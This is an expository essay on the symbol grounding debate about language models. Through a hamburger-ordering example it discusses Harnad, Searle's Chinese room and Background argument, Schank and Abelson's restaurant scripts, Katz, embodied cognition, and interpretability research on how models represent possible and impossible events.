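# The hamburger-ordering example and the grounding of word meaning in bodies, goals and social practice

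## What does someone know who can order a hamburger?

The hamburger example comes from the debate over whether language models understand the words they produce. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and large ones underlie current chatbots. Such a model can write a faultless order for a hamburger. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether this means it understands the word "hamburger". Much of the disagreement is about grounding, which is whatever connects a word to the things, experiences or practices that give it meaning, beyond its connections to other words.

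Suppose a woman who hasn't eaten since seven walks into a burger bar at one o'clock. She joins the line, reads the menu, and says at the till, "Can I get a hamburger, no onions?" She pays, waits, opens the wrapper, finds onions and takes the hamburger back.

Some of what she knows is perceptual and practical. She can tell a hamburger from a hot dog at a glance. She knows roughly what it will weigh, that it takes two hands, and that the sauce will run out of the back if she squeezes. She would struggle to put much of this into words, just as people normally struggle to explain even simple words. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what "red" means. The question always stumps them, although small children easily pick out red things.

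She is also hungry, which explains why she came in and gives her a stake in how the exchange turns out. She also knows about other people. She knows that the people in line are waiting their turn, that "Can I get" is a request rather than a question about her abilities, that she owes money and the restaurant owes her a hamburger, and that she is entitled to complain about the onions. Little of this knowledge is specific to hamburgers, and she could use it just as well to buy a train ticket.

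Different parts of ordering a hamburger support three different claims about meaning. The bodily claim is that nobody fully understands "hamburger" without a history of perceiving and handling such things. The motivational claim is that only a creature with something at stake can understand. The social claim is that meaning lies in shared practices, with roles and standards of correctness that people hold one another to, so understanding a word means being able to take part in those practices.

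These claims can be true or false independently. A robot that recognised, gripped and served hamburgers but never needed anything would meet the bodily requirement but not the motivational one. A hungry newborn has a great deal at stake but has learned almost no social practices. A lifelong vegetarian who works the till has mastered the practice without ever tasting a hamburger. Published arguments do not always separate the claims. In The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world*, Glenberg and Jones use the phrase "paper sandwich wrapper" to argue that understanding includes an object's look, feel and weight, and so what a person can do with it. They also object that GPT-3, an early large language model, has nothing it needs to get done in the world, an objection that could hold even if the argument about the wrapper failed.

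*LLMs and the Human Condition* (Wallis, 2024) explains a real conversation about food using little more than two of the claims, those about motive and practice. In the recorded exchange, a child says "I'm hungry" and his mother answers by asking about his geography homework. After two questions about South American capitals, she offers him cereal. Her first replies share no content with what he said, yet any English speaker can follow the conversation. Wallis proposes that hunger in the mother's presence sets off a familiar routine for getting food, and that "I'm hungry" is its opening move. The mother's reply belongs to another routine, checking homework, which the child recognises and decides to go along with. The account relies almost entirely on hunger and shared routines, and very little on the link between a word and an object. It is a proposal about one transcript and has not been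 tested by experiment, but it is a coherent position for someone who cares about motive and practice and doubts that reference is central to meaning.

### How a language model learns

Developers cut a very large collection of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a program turns each token into a list of numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text, say "I'll have a hamburger and", and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token did come next. If it was "fries", and the network had given "fries" a probability of 0.2, the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.61. A probability of 0.25 would have reduced the penalty to about 1.39. The program slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats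 this process across the whole collection. To write, the finished network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The process never involves an actual hamburger. Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that the model represents a word as numbers that reflect which words it appears with and which other words appear in similar surroundings. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* calls these numerical relations between pieces of text "co-text", to distinguish them from context in the broad sense, which includes the world people live in. The customer has the counter, the smell of frying and the line behind her, while a text-only system, trained on nothing but written language, has only sentences about such things.

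Part of the dispute is whether prediction at this level already amounts to understanding. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in The New Yorker in 2023 that a system has to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word. Wallis (2026) quotes this in *LLMs and the ZPD* and disagrees, using the example of a chatbot that recommends glue on pizza. He argues that making a good pizza is a practice carried out with dough and an oven, whereas the model learned from text the practice of convincing people with words, which it can do well even if the pizza comes out badly. One piece of bad advice doesn't settle the disagreement, since people who understand pizza also give bad advice. Hinton's argument has a gap too, because it assumes that excellent prediction requires understanding, which his critics deny.

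"Trained only on text" is an idealisation. Trott sets aside models that also learn from images, video or simulated environments, as many systems in 2026 do. Developers also adjust these systems using ratings of their answers and train them to use tools such as search engines. An argument about text-only systems therefore does not automatically apply to the chatbot on someone's phone. The idealisation is still useful because it isolates what words alone can supply.

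### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was criticizing a then-popular theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules that respond only to the symbols' shapes. An outsider can interpret such a system's symbols as being about horses or hamburgers. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as the meaning of print in a book depends on readers. He built on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who also drew examples from restaurants. Searle imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes, while understanding no Chinese.

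Harnad's own example is of someone who must learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. She looks up "hamburger" and finds the characters for "bread" and "beef". She looks those up and finds only more characters, never what any of them mean. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered ancient languages under similar conditions by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. In his second version, the learner has neither and must acquire Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, and closer to the situation of a purely symbolic system.

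Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. A creature that sees horses forms what he called iconic representations, internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, which let it judge whether two horses look alike. To identify something as a horse, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, giraffes and stones. The name "horse" attaches to this second representation. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to the senses in this way, a definition can give "zebra" its meaning. Someone who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise one on first seeing it. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows hamburgers and cheese by sight could recognise a cheeseburger the first time they saw one.

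So only some words need direct contact with the world, and later research has tried to count them. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word depends on the words in its definition. Some chains of definitions lead back to the word they started from, so a reader can learn every word from the dictionary only if she already knows at least one word in each of these circles. Kennington, in *Meaning and the world*, reports a 2016 analysis by Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues that put the smallest sufficient set at about 1,000 words for each dictionary they examined. That is a small vocabulary, but Harnad's second learner has difficulty because she starts with none of it.

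It is less obvious that the problem applies to language models, because Harnad raised it about rule-based symbol systems and named neural networks as a natural candidate for the part of the mind that learns to sort horses from mules. In *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, the blogger jacktlab imagines a sceptic and an optimist who disagree about language models. The optimist objects that the models meet very few of Harnad's eight criteria for a symbol system. But the network in Harnad's scheme received sensory input paired with names. A text-only model receives only text, so being a neural network does not by itself give it contact with the things its words name. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) therefore restates the question for vectors, the lists of numbers that language models work with.

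Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects this whole approach. He argues that the symbol grounding problem grew out of the computational theory of mind, and that it arises for natural language only if one presupposes questionable theories of meaning. If he is right, the dictionary case shows how hard it would be to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, but tells us little about what it is to know Chinese. Harnad still thinks the problem matters, and in a later blog post, *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding*, he argues that the debate over ChatGPT depends on it.

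### What meaning is and how people come by it

Gubelmann's objection points to a distinction that is often blurred in the debate. Bodies and practices might be part of what meaning is, or they might only be how people happen to acquire it. Many people learn to count on their fingers, for example, but fingers are not part of what "seven" means, and someone who learned another way would understand the word just as well.

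Much of the evidence concerns how children acquire language. Kennington observes that children know hunger and thirst before they know there are words for them, and learn the words later, in conversation. He cites figures showing that only about 10% of a four-year-old's vocabulary is abstract, compared with about 40% at age twelve. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024), likewise lists bodily sensations, emotions and being hungry among the things that contribute to human language learning. This evidence doesn't show that a system with a different history must lack understanding. That would follow only if understanding can't be acquired another way, or if people still rely on bodily experience to understand words after learning them.

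Some statements of the bodily claim are ambiguous. In *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) write that meaning emerges from direct interaction between an agent and the world. "Emerges" might describe where meaning comes from or what it is made of. Trott separates the possibilities more carefully. Adults who read about an action may re-create some of the associated seeing and moving in their brains. Comprehension may depend on this re-creation, or the re-creation may be a by-product. It may also be necessary only while a child is learning, and later give way to more efficient processes.

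The answer may also vary from word to word. Jacktlab contrasts "rook" with "dog". Someone who knows how a rook moves, where it starts and how many each side has knows everything the word requires, even if the piece is a coin or a thumbtack. But a foreigner could know everything about how the Chinese word for "dog" combines with other Chinese words and still have no idea which animal it names. Even the chess example is open to a social objection. *Understanding AI* (2024), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that the program MuZero does not strictly "play" chess, because playing is a public activity that people share and the program has no part in it. A person could accept both points by saying that the rules define what a rook is but only participants play. "Hamburger" has something in common with both "rook" and "dog", since it names a menu item, largely defined by rules and prices, as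 well as a hot, physical thing that someone will eat.

### Using a word, referring with it and having the experience

A tourist reads a sentence aloud from a phrasebook, without knowing which sounds mean what, and gets a hamburger. He has used the word for hamburger correctly, but it is less clear whether he referred to hamburgers with it. If he did, he relied on the people who wrote the phrasebook. A vegetarian cashier who has never eaten a hamburger uses the word correctly and plainly refers to hamburgers with it all day. It would be odd to say that she does not know what the word means.

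A child can also use a word successfully before knowing what it refers to. Wallis (in the 2026 paper) imagines a toddler, Amara, who says "duck" on waking. Her grandfather thinks she wants to visit the pond and takes her there. Amara can now use the sound to get a trip to the pond, and Wallis suggests that she learns later that it stands for the birds.

For reasons like these, *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) disputes the assumption that understanding is a single thing. It distinguishes knowledge of relations within language, the ability to identify the things and situations that words describe, the ability to interpret other people's intentions, and possibly a fourth, the ability to try to carry out the action mentioned. A text-only system might do very well on the first and poorly on the last. The question of whether it understands "hamburger" then has no useful yes-or-no answer until someone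 specifies which ability they mean.

Consciousness is another separate question. A baby feels hunger but understands no words, so feeling is not sufficient for understanding. Whether it is necessary is disputed. Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether his grounded system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He added that passing would not guarantee that the system had captured "subjective meaning", although he thought it was as close as anyone could hope to get. A chatbot's flawless use of "hungry" therefore doesn't establish whether it feels anything. Proof that it felt nothing would show that it misunderstood the word only if understanding "hungry" requires having been hungry.

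## Can everything behind the order be written down?

In the mid-1970s a group at Yale University tried to write down what a restaurant customer knows, in a form that a computer could use. Its central idea came from the artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson. They started from the fact that people leave out most events when they tell a story. Someone who hears that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left will assume that he ate it, although the storyteller never said so. Schank and Abelson proposed that listeners fill such gaps from a script, a stored sequence of the standard events and roles in a familiar situation.

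### The restaurant script

*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) sets out a restaurant script adapted from Schank and Abelson. It has five roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner) and six props (tables, menu, food, bill, money and tip). Before the script can begin, the customer must be hungry and have money. When it ends, she is no longer hungry, she has less money and the owner has more. The script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and exiting), and each lists its steps in order. The ordering scene starts with the customer picking up the menu and ends with the cook preparing the food. Each role also limits who can fill it. A waiter has to be a living human being, can be a man or a woman, and doesn't normally wear a suit of armour.

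Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, wrote the steps in a code of a few basic acts. ATRANS stands for a transfer of possession, such as receiving a menu or paying a cashier. MTRANS stands for passing on information, such as telling the waitress the order, and INGEST stands for eating. Each act creates the conditions for the next one, so the script is a chain of causes as well as a list. As the lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text* explain, the code also lets one script entry cover many differently worded sentences, because they all reduce to the same coded act.

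The Yale group's program, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), turned each sentence of a story into this code and looked for a script with a matching entry. It then filled the open places in the script with details from the story and added the standard events the storyteller had skipped. In a session reproduced in *Understanding Connected Text*, John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog, but the restaurant has none, so he asks for a hamburger. It arrives burnt and he leaves. When asked why John didn't eat the hamburger, SAM answered that it was overdone. When asked whether he paid, it answered that he was angry about the hamburger and so he left. The story contains no statement that John didn't eat, didn't pay or was angry.

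Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) describes how the program arrived at answers like these. The restaurant script included side paths for common setbacks, such as having no free tables, and SAM could explain a customer's departure by naming the setback that came before it. For other "why" questions, it used a small hierarchy of goals with eating at the top. It could answer that John went to the restaurant so he could eat, and that the hostess gave him a menu so he could order. But the script had no answer to "Why did John order a hamburger?" Lehnert classed this with questions that need information from outside the script, and wrote that little could be said about them until the group had developed other structures.

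There is good evidence that people carry something like these scripts in memory. Bower and colleagues asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list about 20 things people generally do when they eat at a fancy restaurant. Of the 730 entries on their lists, only four were actions that no other student listed. In other experiments, people who read a story based on a script tended to remember reading about standard actions that the story had left out.

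The students also wrote entries like "He ate his soup" without describing how he dipped the spoon, lifted it and blew on it. Bower and colleagues suggest that such detail is unnecessary because people already know how to eat soup. The list is detailed enough for a reader who has that skill, but a program that has only the list has no other information about eating soup.

SAM's designers knew that unusual events were a problem. In one of Lehnert's examples, a waiter drops John's hamburger on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it and leaves. A person who wonders why John ate it will guess that he didn't see it fall. To make the same guess, a program would need to recognize that dropping the food matters, that a customer who knew would normally refuse it, and that this customer may not have known. Lehnert treated the general problem as far from solved. She pointed out that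 smoke from a wall is alarming while smoke from an open barbecue pit in a steak house is normal, and it is hard to say in advance how a program should tell them apart.

One remedy was to write more scripts. Schank had a separate one for complaining, which a program could attach to the restaurant script when a customer found his hamburger tasteless and asked the waitress to yell at the chef. The woman in the burger bar would need another variant, because she pays before she eats and has no waiter. Programs of this kind also had to choose the right script. According to *Understanding Connected Text*, a related program called FRUMP processed a headline about the Pope's death shaking the Western Hemisphere and reported an earthquake. These examples show that a short list of scripts soon meets cases it doesn't cover, but they don't prove that a longer list would have failed.

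### The Chinese room

The best-known attack on this research applies even if the script is complete. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle took the Yale program as his example and granted that it performed perfectly. In his story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether the man ate it, anyone would say no. If the man is instead very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, anyone would say yes. Searle accepted that Schank's machines could give these answers and did not object to using such programs to test psychological theories. He rejected the stronger claims that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

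The Chinese room has the same parts as the Yale program. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the rules "the program", and the characters he hands back "answers to the questions". He also answers questions about English stories. After enough practice, his Chinese answers seem as good as a native speaker's, and people outside can't tell that he understands the English stories but, as he says, nothing of the Chinese. He concludes that following a program can't be sufficient for understanding, because he follows one in the room and does not understand.

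According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored characters understands Chinese, even though the man, who is only one component, does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. A defender of the systems reply can reject this, since the memorised program might be a separate system that shares the man's brain but not his knowledge. Searle replied that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese part knows more than that, so Searle's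 opponents can accuse him of assuming his conclusion, just as he accuses them. He also argued that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can ask a stomach about a story and get a sensible answer.

The robot reply is closer to the view that meaning needs a body. Its supporters propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see, walk, hammer nails and eat. Searle observed that adding causal contact with the world already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this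 and is still only matching shapes.

Searle's argument works best against a robot whose camera sends in additional arbitrary symbols. Harnad's iconic representations keep something of a horse's shape, so a person who handled them might learn something about horses. The argument also depends on what the man in the robot notices, which brings back the systems reply. Searle thought that people are machines of a kind, and that a different physical system might understand if it had the relevant causal powers of a brain. He objected to the idea that running the right program is enough by itself.

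Searle supposes that the rule book works for every story, including those with dropped hamburgers and smoking walls, but his argument leaves open whether anyone could write such a program. Two years earlier he had published a different argument, also about a hamburger, that gives a reason to doubt that anyone could.

### A hamburger in a block of plastic

Searle's *Literal Meaning* (1978) argues against the common view that the meanings of a sentence's words and the rules of grammar fix its literal meaning, whatever the context. On this view, the literal meaning of a statement determines what would make it true, and context matters only in limited ways that leave the literal meaning unchanged. "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, because "I" refers to different people. A speaker can also mean something other than what the sentence means, as in irony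 or metaphor.

Searle began with the sentence "The cat is on the mat". If a cat and a mat are floating together in outer space, there is no up or down, so it isn't clear whether the cat is on the mat or the mat is on the cat. Adding a condition that the sentence applies only in a gravitational field would wrongly rule out some literal uses. Travellers strapped into a spaceship might watch pairs of cats and mats drift past the window, some one way up and some the other, and "The cat is on the mat" would be a good literal description there.

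Searle then turns to orders and requests, which aren't true or false but have obedience conditions, meaning what must happen for someone to have carried them out. He imagines walking into a restaurant, determined to say exactly what he means, and ordering a hamburger "medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, but easy on the relish". The kitchen sends out a hamburger that meets this description but is encased in a cubic yard of solid plastic that would take a jackhammer to break open. Or the hamburger is a mile wide, and the staff deliver it by smashing down a wall and sliding one edge inside. Searle is inclined to say that neither delivery fulfills his order. In a note, he credits the plastic example to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of artificial intelligence, who had suggested it in a discussion of another issue.

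Searle argues that the customer said literally what he meant, without being vague, ambiguous or ironic, even though he didn't rule out a hamburger that was in plastic or a mile wide. If every strange delivery showed that a customer had failed to say what he meant, nobody could ever say what they meant, because someone could always think of another strange delivery. Searle concludes that the literal meaning of the order fixes its obedience conditions only against a set of background assumptions, which he later called the Background.

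Searle gives two reasons why writing the assumptions into the sentence would not solve the problem. First, they are indefinite in number, so the writer would never know when to stop. After covering plastic and size, the writer would still have to cover temperature, age, and whether the waiter puts the hamburger on the table or in the customer's coat pocket. Second, every clause that states an assumption needs further assumptions before it can be applied. Suppose the customer adds that he must be able to eat the hamburger. The one in plastic would still qualify, because he could eat it after an hour with a jackhammer. Adding "without tools" would exclude that hamburger, but it also seems to rule out a knife and fork.

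The assumptions also change with the situation, as the spaceship example showed. Searle notes that we can easily imagine circumstances in which the strange delivery would fulfil the order. A museum curator who wanted a hamburger for a permanent exhibition might be delighted with the block of plastic. A general clause against plastic would wrongly rule out the delivery she wanted, and an exception for curators would require a way of recognising the relevant ones.

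Searle described his argument as a few examples with hints about how to generalise them, and admitted that the examples are so odd that people may not trust their intuitions about them. He left open whether a sentence such as "3 + 4 = 7" depends on background assumptions in the same way. He accepted that sentences have literal meanings, but thought these are relative to background assumptions, just as motion is relative to a frame of reference and is still motion. Most importantly for the Yale project, he had argued only against listing the assumptions separately for each sentence. Someone might still specify, all at once, everything that people take for granted in using language. Searle thought this would be enormously difficult in practice, but said that his arguments did not settle whether it was possible in theory.

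The conclusion also applies to thought and perception. If someone silently expects a medium-rare hamburger, the plastic block would not be what she expected, even though she never thought about plastic. Seeing that a cat is on a mat depends on assuming gravity, which makes one of them the upper one but isn't itself seen. So having a body and senses would not remove the need for a background, although people might acquire one that way. Searle adds that, if he is right, there is no sharp line between knowing a language and knowing about the world.

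### Katz and the meaning of the sentence alone

The philosopher and linguist Jerrold Katz wanted to keep that line. He had proposed a test for isolating the meaning of a sentence, in which an ideal speaker receives an anonymous letter containing only that sentence, with no clue about who sent it, why, or in what circumstances. Whatever the speaker could understand from the letter belongs to the sentence's meaning, and anything else people gather from hearing the sentence on a real occasion comes from the occasion. Katz defended this context-free meaning against Searle in *Literal Meaning and Logical Theory* (1981).

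On a view like Katz's, the sentence is a request for a hamburger with certain features, and it means the same in a restaurant, a museum or an anonymous letter. The hamburger in plastic has those features, so the kitchen has met the literal request while ignoring what any customer would want. Customers do make assumptions about plastic, but these belong to a theory of how people cooperate, not to a theory of what sentences mean.

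Searle had tried to block this move in advance by insisting that his customer means exactly what the sentence means, which leaves no difference between speaker meaning and sentence meaning for the extra assumptions to explain. A follower of Katz can answer that there is a difference, because the customer also means that he wants lunch. The central disagreement is whether the plastic block fulfils the order literally but uselessly or does not fulfil it at all. Ordinary speakers might say either, and the choice depends partly on how one wants to use the word "meaning".

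Katz's position is attractive as an explanation of how people can understand a new sentence from its words and grammar. It is less helpful for building a program that works as a waiter. The program needs the background assumptions whether they belong to the sentence or to cooperation, and if it knew only what the anonymous letter conveys, it would send out hamburgers encased in plastic. Katz and Searle differ on how to describe such a program. On Katz's view, it could understand the order perfectly and still fill it badly, while on Searle's view, filling it badly would count against its understanding of the order.

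### Abilities and learning

In his book *Intentionality* (1983), Searle returned to the question he had left open and gave a stronger account of the Background, which he now held to consist of abilities, habits and ways of dealing with things, not beliefs or any other kind of representation. One of his examples is learning to ski. A beginner follows instructions such as keeping the weight on the downhill ski. Searle thought that practice makes these instructions irrelevant to an expert, because her body responds to the slope without them, whereas on the usual account she has absorbed them and follows them unconsciously.

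If this is right, even talking of "assumptions" in the restaurant is misleading. The customer knows how to deal with restaurants and would be astonished by the block, but she doesn't hold a belief that her hamburger will be free of plastic, alongside thousands of similar beliefs about concrete, glass and ice. This would also stop the regress. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one, so at some point people must just be able to act. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who influenced Searle, had made a similar point about following rules.

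A machine may be able to acquire an ability even if nobody can write it down as a list of beliefs. No one taught the cashier in the burger bar a rule against plastic blocks. She learned what counts as serving a hamburger from years of meals, instructions and corrections, and from that limited experience she can deal with deliveries nobody has described to her. Searle's regress shows that her ability can't consist entirely of an explicit specification, but it can't show that the ability is impossible to acquire in general, because she has it.

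The difference matters for language models because their developers don't give them a restaurant script. Training changes a very large number of weights, and an assumption can affect those changes without anyone putting it into words. The regress concerns stated assumptions, so a network might respond appropriately to an indefinite range of restaurant situations without containing a list of them, much as the cashier does. The regress argument is a serious objection to hand-written scripts, but it is not, by itself, as serious an objection to learning.

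It also does not show that learning from text succeeds. People seldom write about what they take for granted, and no restaurant review mentions that the hamburger was less than a mile wide. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, note that writing on the internet overrepresents unlikely events and includes a great deal of fantasy and some nonsense. A model has to learn about ordinary life from text that people wrote mostly when something seemed worth mentioning. But those people had the Background, and it shaped what surprised them, what they complained about and which questions they never had to ask. Researchers can test how much of the Background a model can recover.

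A good result on such a test would not refute the Chinese room argument. A language model's calculations are ordinary arithmetic, and a person with enough time and paper could carry them out by hand without understanding the words. Searle considered a similar case, a program that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes laid out like the brain, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. So people who accept his argument will not be persuaded that learning gives a model understanding. But those who doubted language models because nobody can list the Background need another reason.

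### Snow, fire and yesterday

Lepori and colleagues tested one small part of what a restaurant customer takes for granted, which is what can and can't happen. Their examples include four ways of chilling a drink. Using ice is probable, using snow is improbable but possible, and using fire is impossible because it would break the laws of nature. They call using yesterday inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that could chill a drink, even in a world with different physics.

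People use more than likelihood to tell these categories apart. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that people can distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they give both about the same likelihood, close to zero. The most obvious measure to take from a language model is also a likelihood, the probability of a whole sentence, which researchers calculate by combining the probabilities the model gives each token. If the model had learned what is possible, one might expect it to give sentences about impossible events lower probabilities than sentences about unlikely ones.

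Language models often fail to give an unlikely event a higher probability than an impossible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in which either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. An explorer could do this, though it would be strange, and a brake could not. But "brake" is more closely associated with "car" than "explorer" is. Under certain conditions, every model tested, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance at giving the possible sentences higher probabilities.

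Lepori and colleagues suspected that sentence probabilities were a poor guide to what the models represent, since many other things affect those probabilities, so they looked inside the models instead. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for each token in a sentence. The researchers took the list for the full stop at the end of each sentence. For pairs of sentences that differ only in category, such as a drink cooled with fire and a drink cooled with snow, they subtracted one list from the other, then averaged the differences across many pairs. The average, which they call a modal difference vector, is a direction inside the model that runs from one category towards the other.

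To classify a new pair of sentences, they multiplied each number in a sentence's list by the matching number in the vector and added the products. Suppose each list has only two numbers and the vector from improbable to impossible is (2, 3). A sentence with the list (1, 2) scores 2 + 6 = 8, and one with the list (2, 1) scores 4 + 3 = 7. The method then labels the sentence with the higher score as the impossible one, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

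The team studied 11 models from four families (GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2), with up to 13 billion parameters. They built the vectors from the sentences in *Shades of Zero*, which estimates that the sentences in all four categories are about equally common in ordinary text. A model is therefore less likely to succeed by tracking how often similar wording appeared in its training text. The team then tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences. Some of these broke different rules from the originals, for example by describing biological impossibilities or a laptop that buys a teacher.

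In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors separated every pair of categories in the test collections at least as well as sentence probability did. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as one in which either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), an announcement of the study, reports an accuracy of roughly 85% even for similar categories such as improbable and impossible events, which is well above guessing but still wrong for about one pair in seven. Results for smaller models were mixed.

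The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order as models grew larger and as training went on. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues point out that young children also struggle with that last distinction. The similarity is suggestive, but it may only mean that fine distinctions are harder than coarse ones for any learner.

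People don't always agree about what is possible. As a further test, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts, from a sentence's position along the vectors, what share of people will call the event possible. For each sentence, they fitted the model to the other sentences before making the prediction. Some of their examples are below, all from the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

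| "Someone is about to..." | People who said it was possible | Prediction from the vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors match people's opinions fairly closely, including their uncertainty about five days without sleep, while sentence probability hardly distinguishes a road from a cloud. The researchers picked out these examples, but the vectors also did better than sentence probability across the full collections. Fitting the predictions required human answers, however. The result shows that the model contains the information in a simple form, but not how far it relies on that information when it writes.

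Lepori and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that it does. They enlarged a vector and added it to a model's internal numbers while the model was completing sentences. Without any added vector, the smaller Gemma 2 model continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with phrases such as "tape measure" and "ruler". The vector for impossible events produced "telescope" and "microscope", and the vector for inconceivable events produced "team" and "word". Other attempts failed. With the vector for inconceivable events, the Llama model still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat. Together with the parking tickets, this suggests that a model can contain a distinction that doesn't show in what it writes.

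All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The findings still count against the idea that a network trained to predict text can learn only which words go together, because the vectors separated events correctly in sentences where word association would have given the wrong answer. The model evidently could learn from text that fire doesn't cool drinks, though someone first had to learn it from the world.

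To fill the order in Searle's example, the kitchen has to know more than what is possible. Cooling a drink with snow is improbable but still fulfils an order for a cold drink. Serving a hamburger in a cubic yard of plastic is also improbable, but the customer couldn't eat it. A model could sort every event into the right one of the four categories and still not distinguish between these two deliveries. To test Searle's point directly, researchers would have to describe strange deliveries to a model, ask which ones fulfil the order, and then ask again with a museum curator as the customer.

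## Does understanding the word depend on perceiving and acting?

The woman in the burger bar would see at once that she couldn't pick up or bite a hamburger in a block of plastic. According to the embodied account of meaning, this reaction draws on the same resources that let her understand the word "hamburger". On this account, when she hears the word, her brain partly re-creates the experience of seeing, gripping, smelling and biting a hamburger, and an object she can't grip or bite doesn't match that experience.

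The idea goes back at least to 1874, when the neurologist Carl Wernicke, whom Trott quotes, wrote that the concept of a bell is formed by linked memories of how bells look, feel and sound. The best-known modern version is the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbols. In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?* introduces it by comparing two ways of writing a number. The digit "2" has nothing in common with a pair of things, and people could have used "3" instead. Two dots stand for two because there are two of them. Barsalou thought that concepts are more like the dots. In his theory, someone who thinks about an apple reactivates some of what went on in her brain when she saw, held and tasted apples. She normally doesn't notice this, so the theory doesn't predict that she will taste an apple whenever she hears the word.

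Barsalou gives the senses a larger role than Harnad does. Harnad proposed that the senses give names their meaning and that a system can then combine the names as symbols. Barsalou holds that thinking itself uses material from the senses.

### Working out what an object can do

The psychologist Arthur Glenberg put more weight on action. He held that a situation's meaning for an animal is the set of actions available to it there. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, applied this to language, using the sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb". A listener first connects each phrase to an object or to a perceptual symbol of one. She then works out the object's affordances, the uses it offers to a creature with a given body. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Finally, she tries to combine the possible actions, using the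 grammar to work out who does what. The sentence makes sense to her if the combined actions could be carried out, so it would stop making sense if she learned that Jareb was a pet fish.

The listener's goals and past learning also affect how she understands a word. A museum chair would hold her weight, but she has learned not to sit on the exhibits. Glenberg and Robertson call the way these influences fit together "meshing", and they think it depends on physical limits rather than rules of logic. For example, a person can sit and eat at the same time but can't sit and jump.

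Meshing offers an answer to Searle's puzzle about the plastic block. The customer wants to eat the hamburger, which involves gripping and biting it, and the block prevents both. The museum curator only wants to display it, so the block doesn't get in the way. Neither needs a clause about plastic. But this answer assumes that people can work out what they could do with objects they have never encountered, and that ability also needs explaining.

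### Leaves, water and a forgotten pillow

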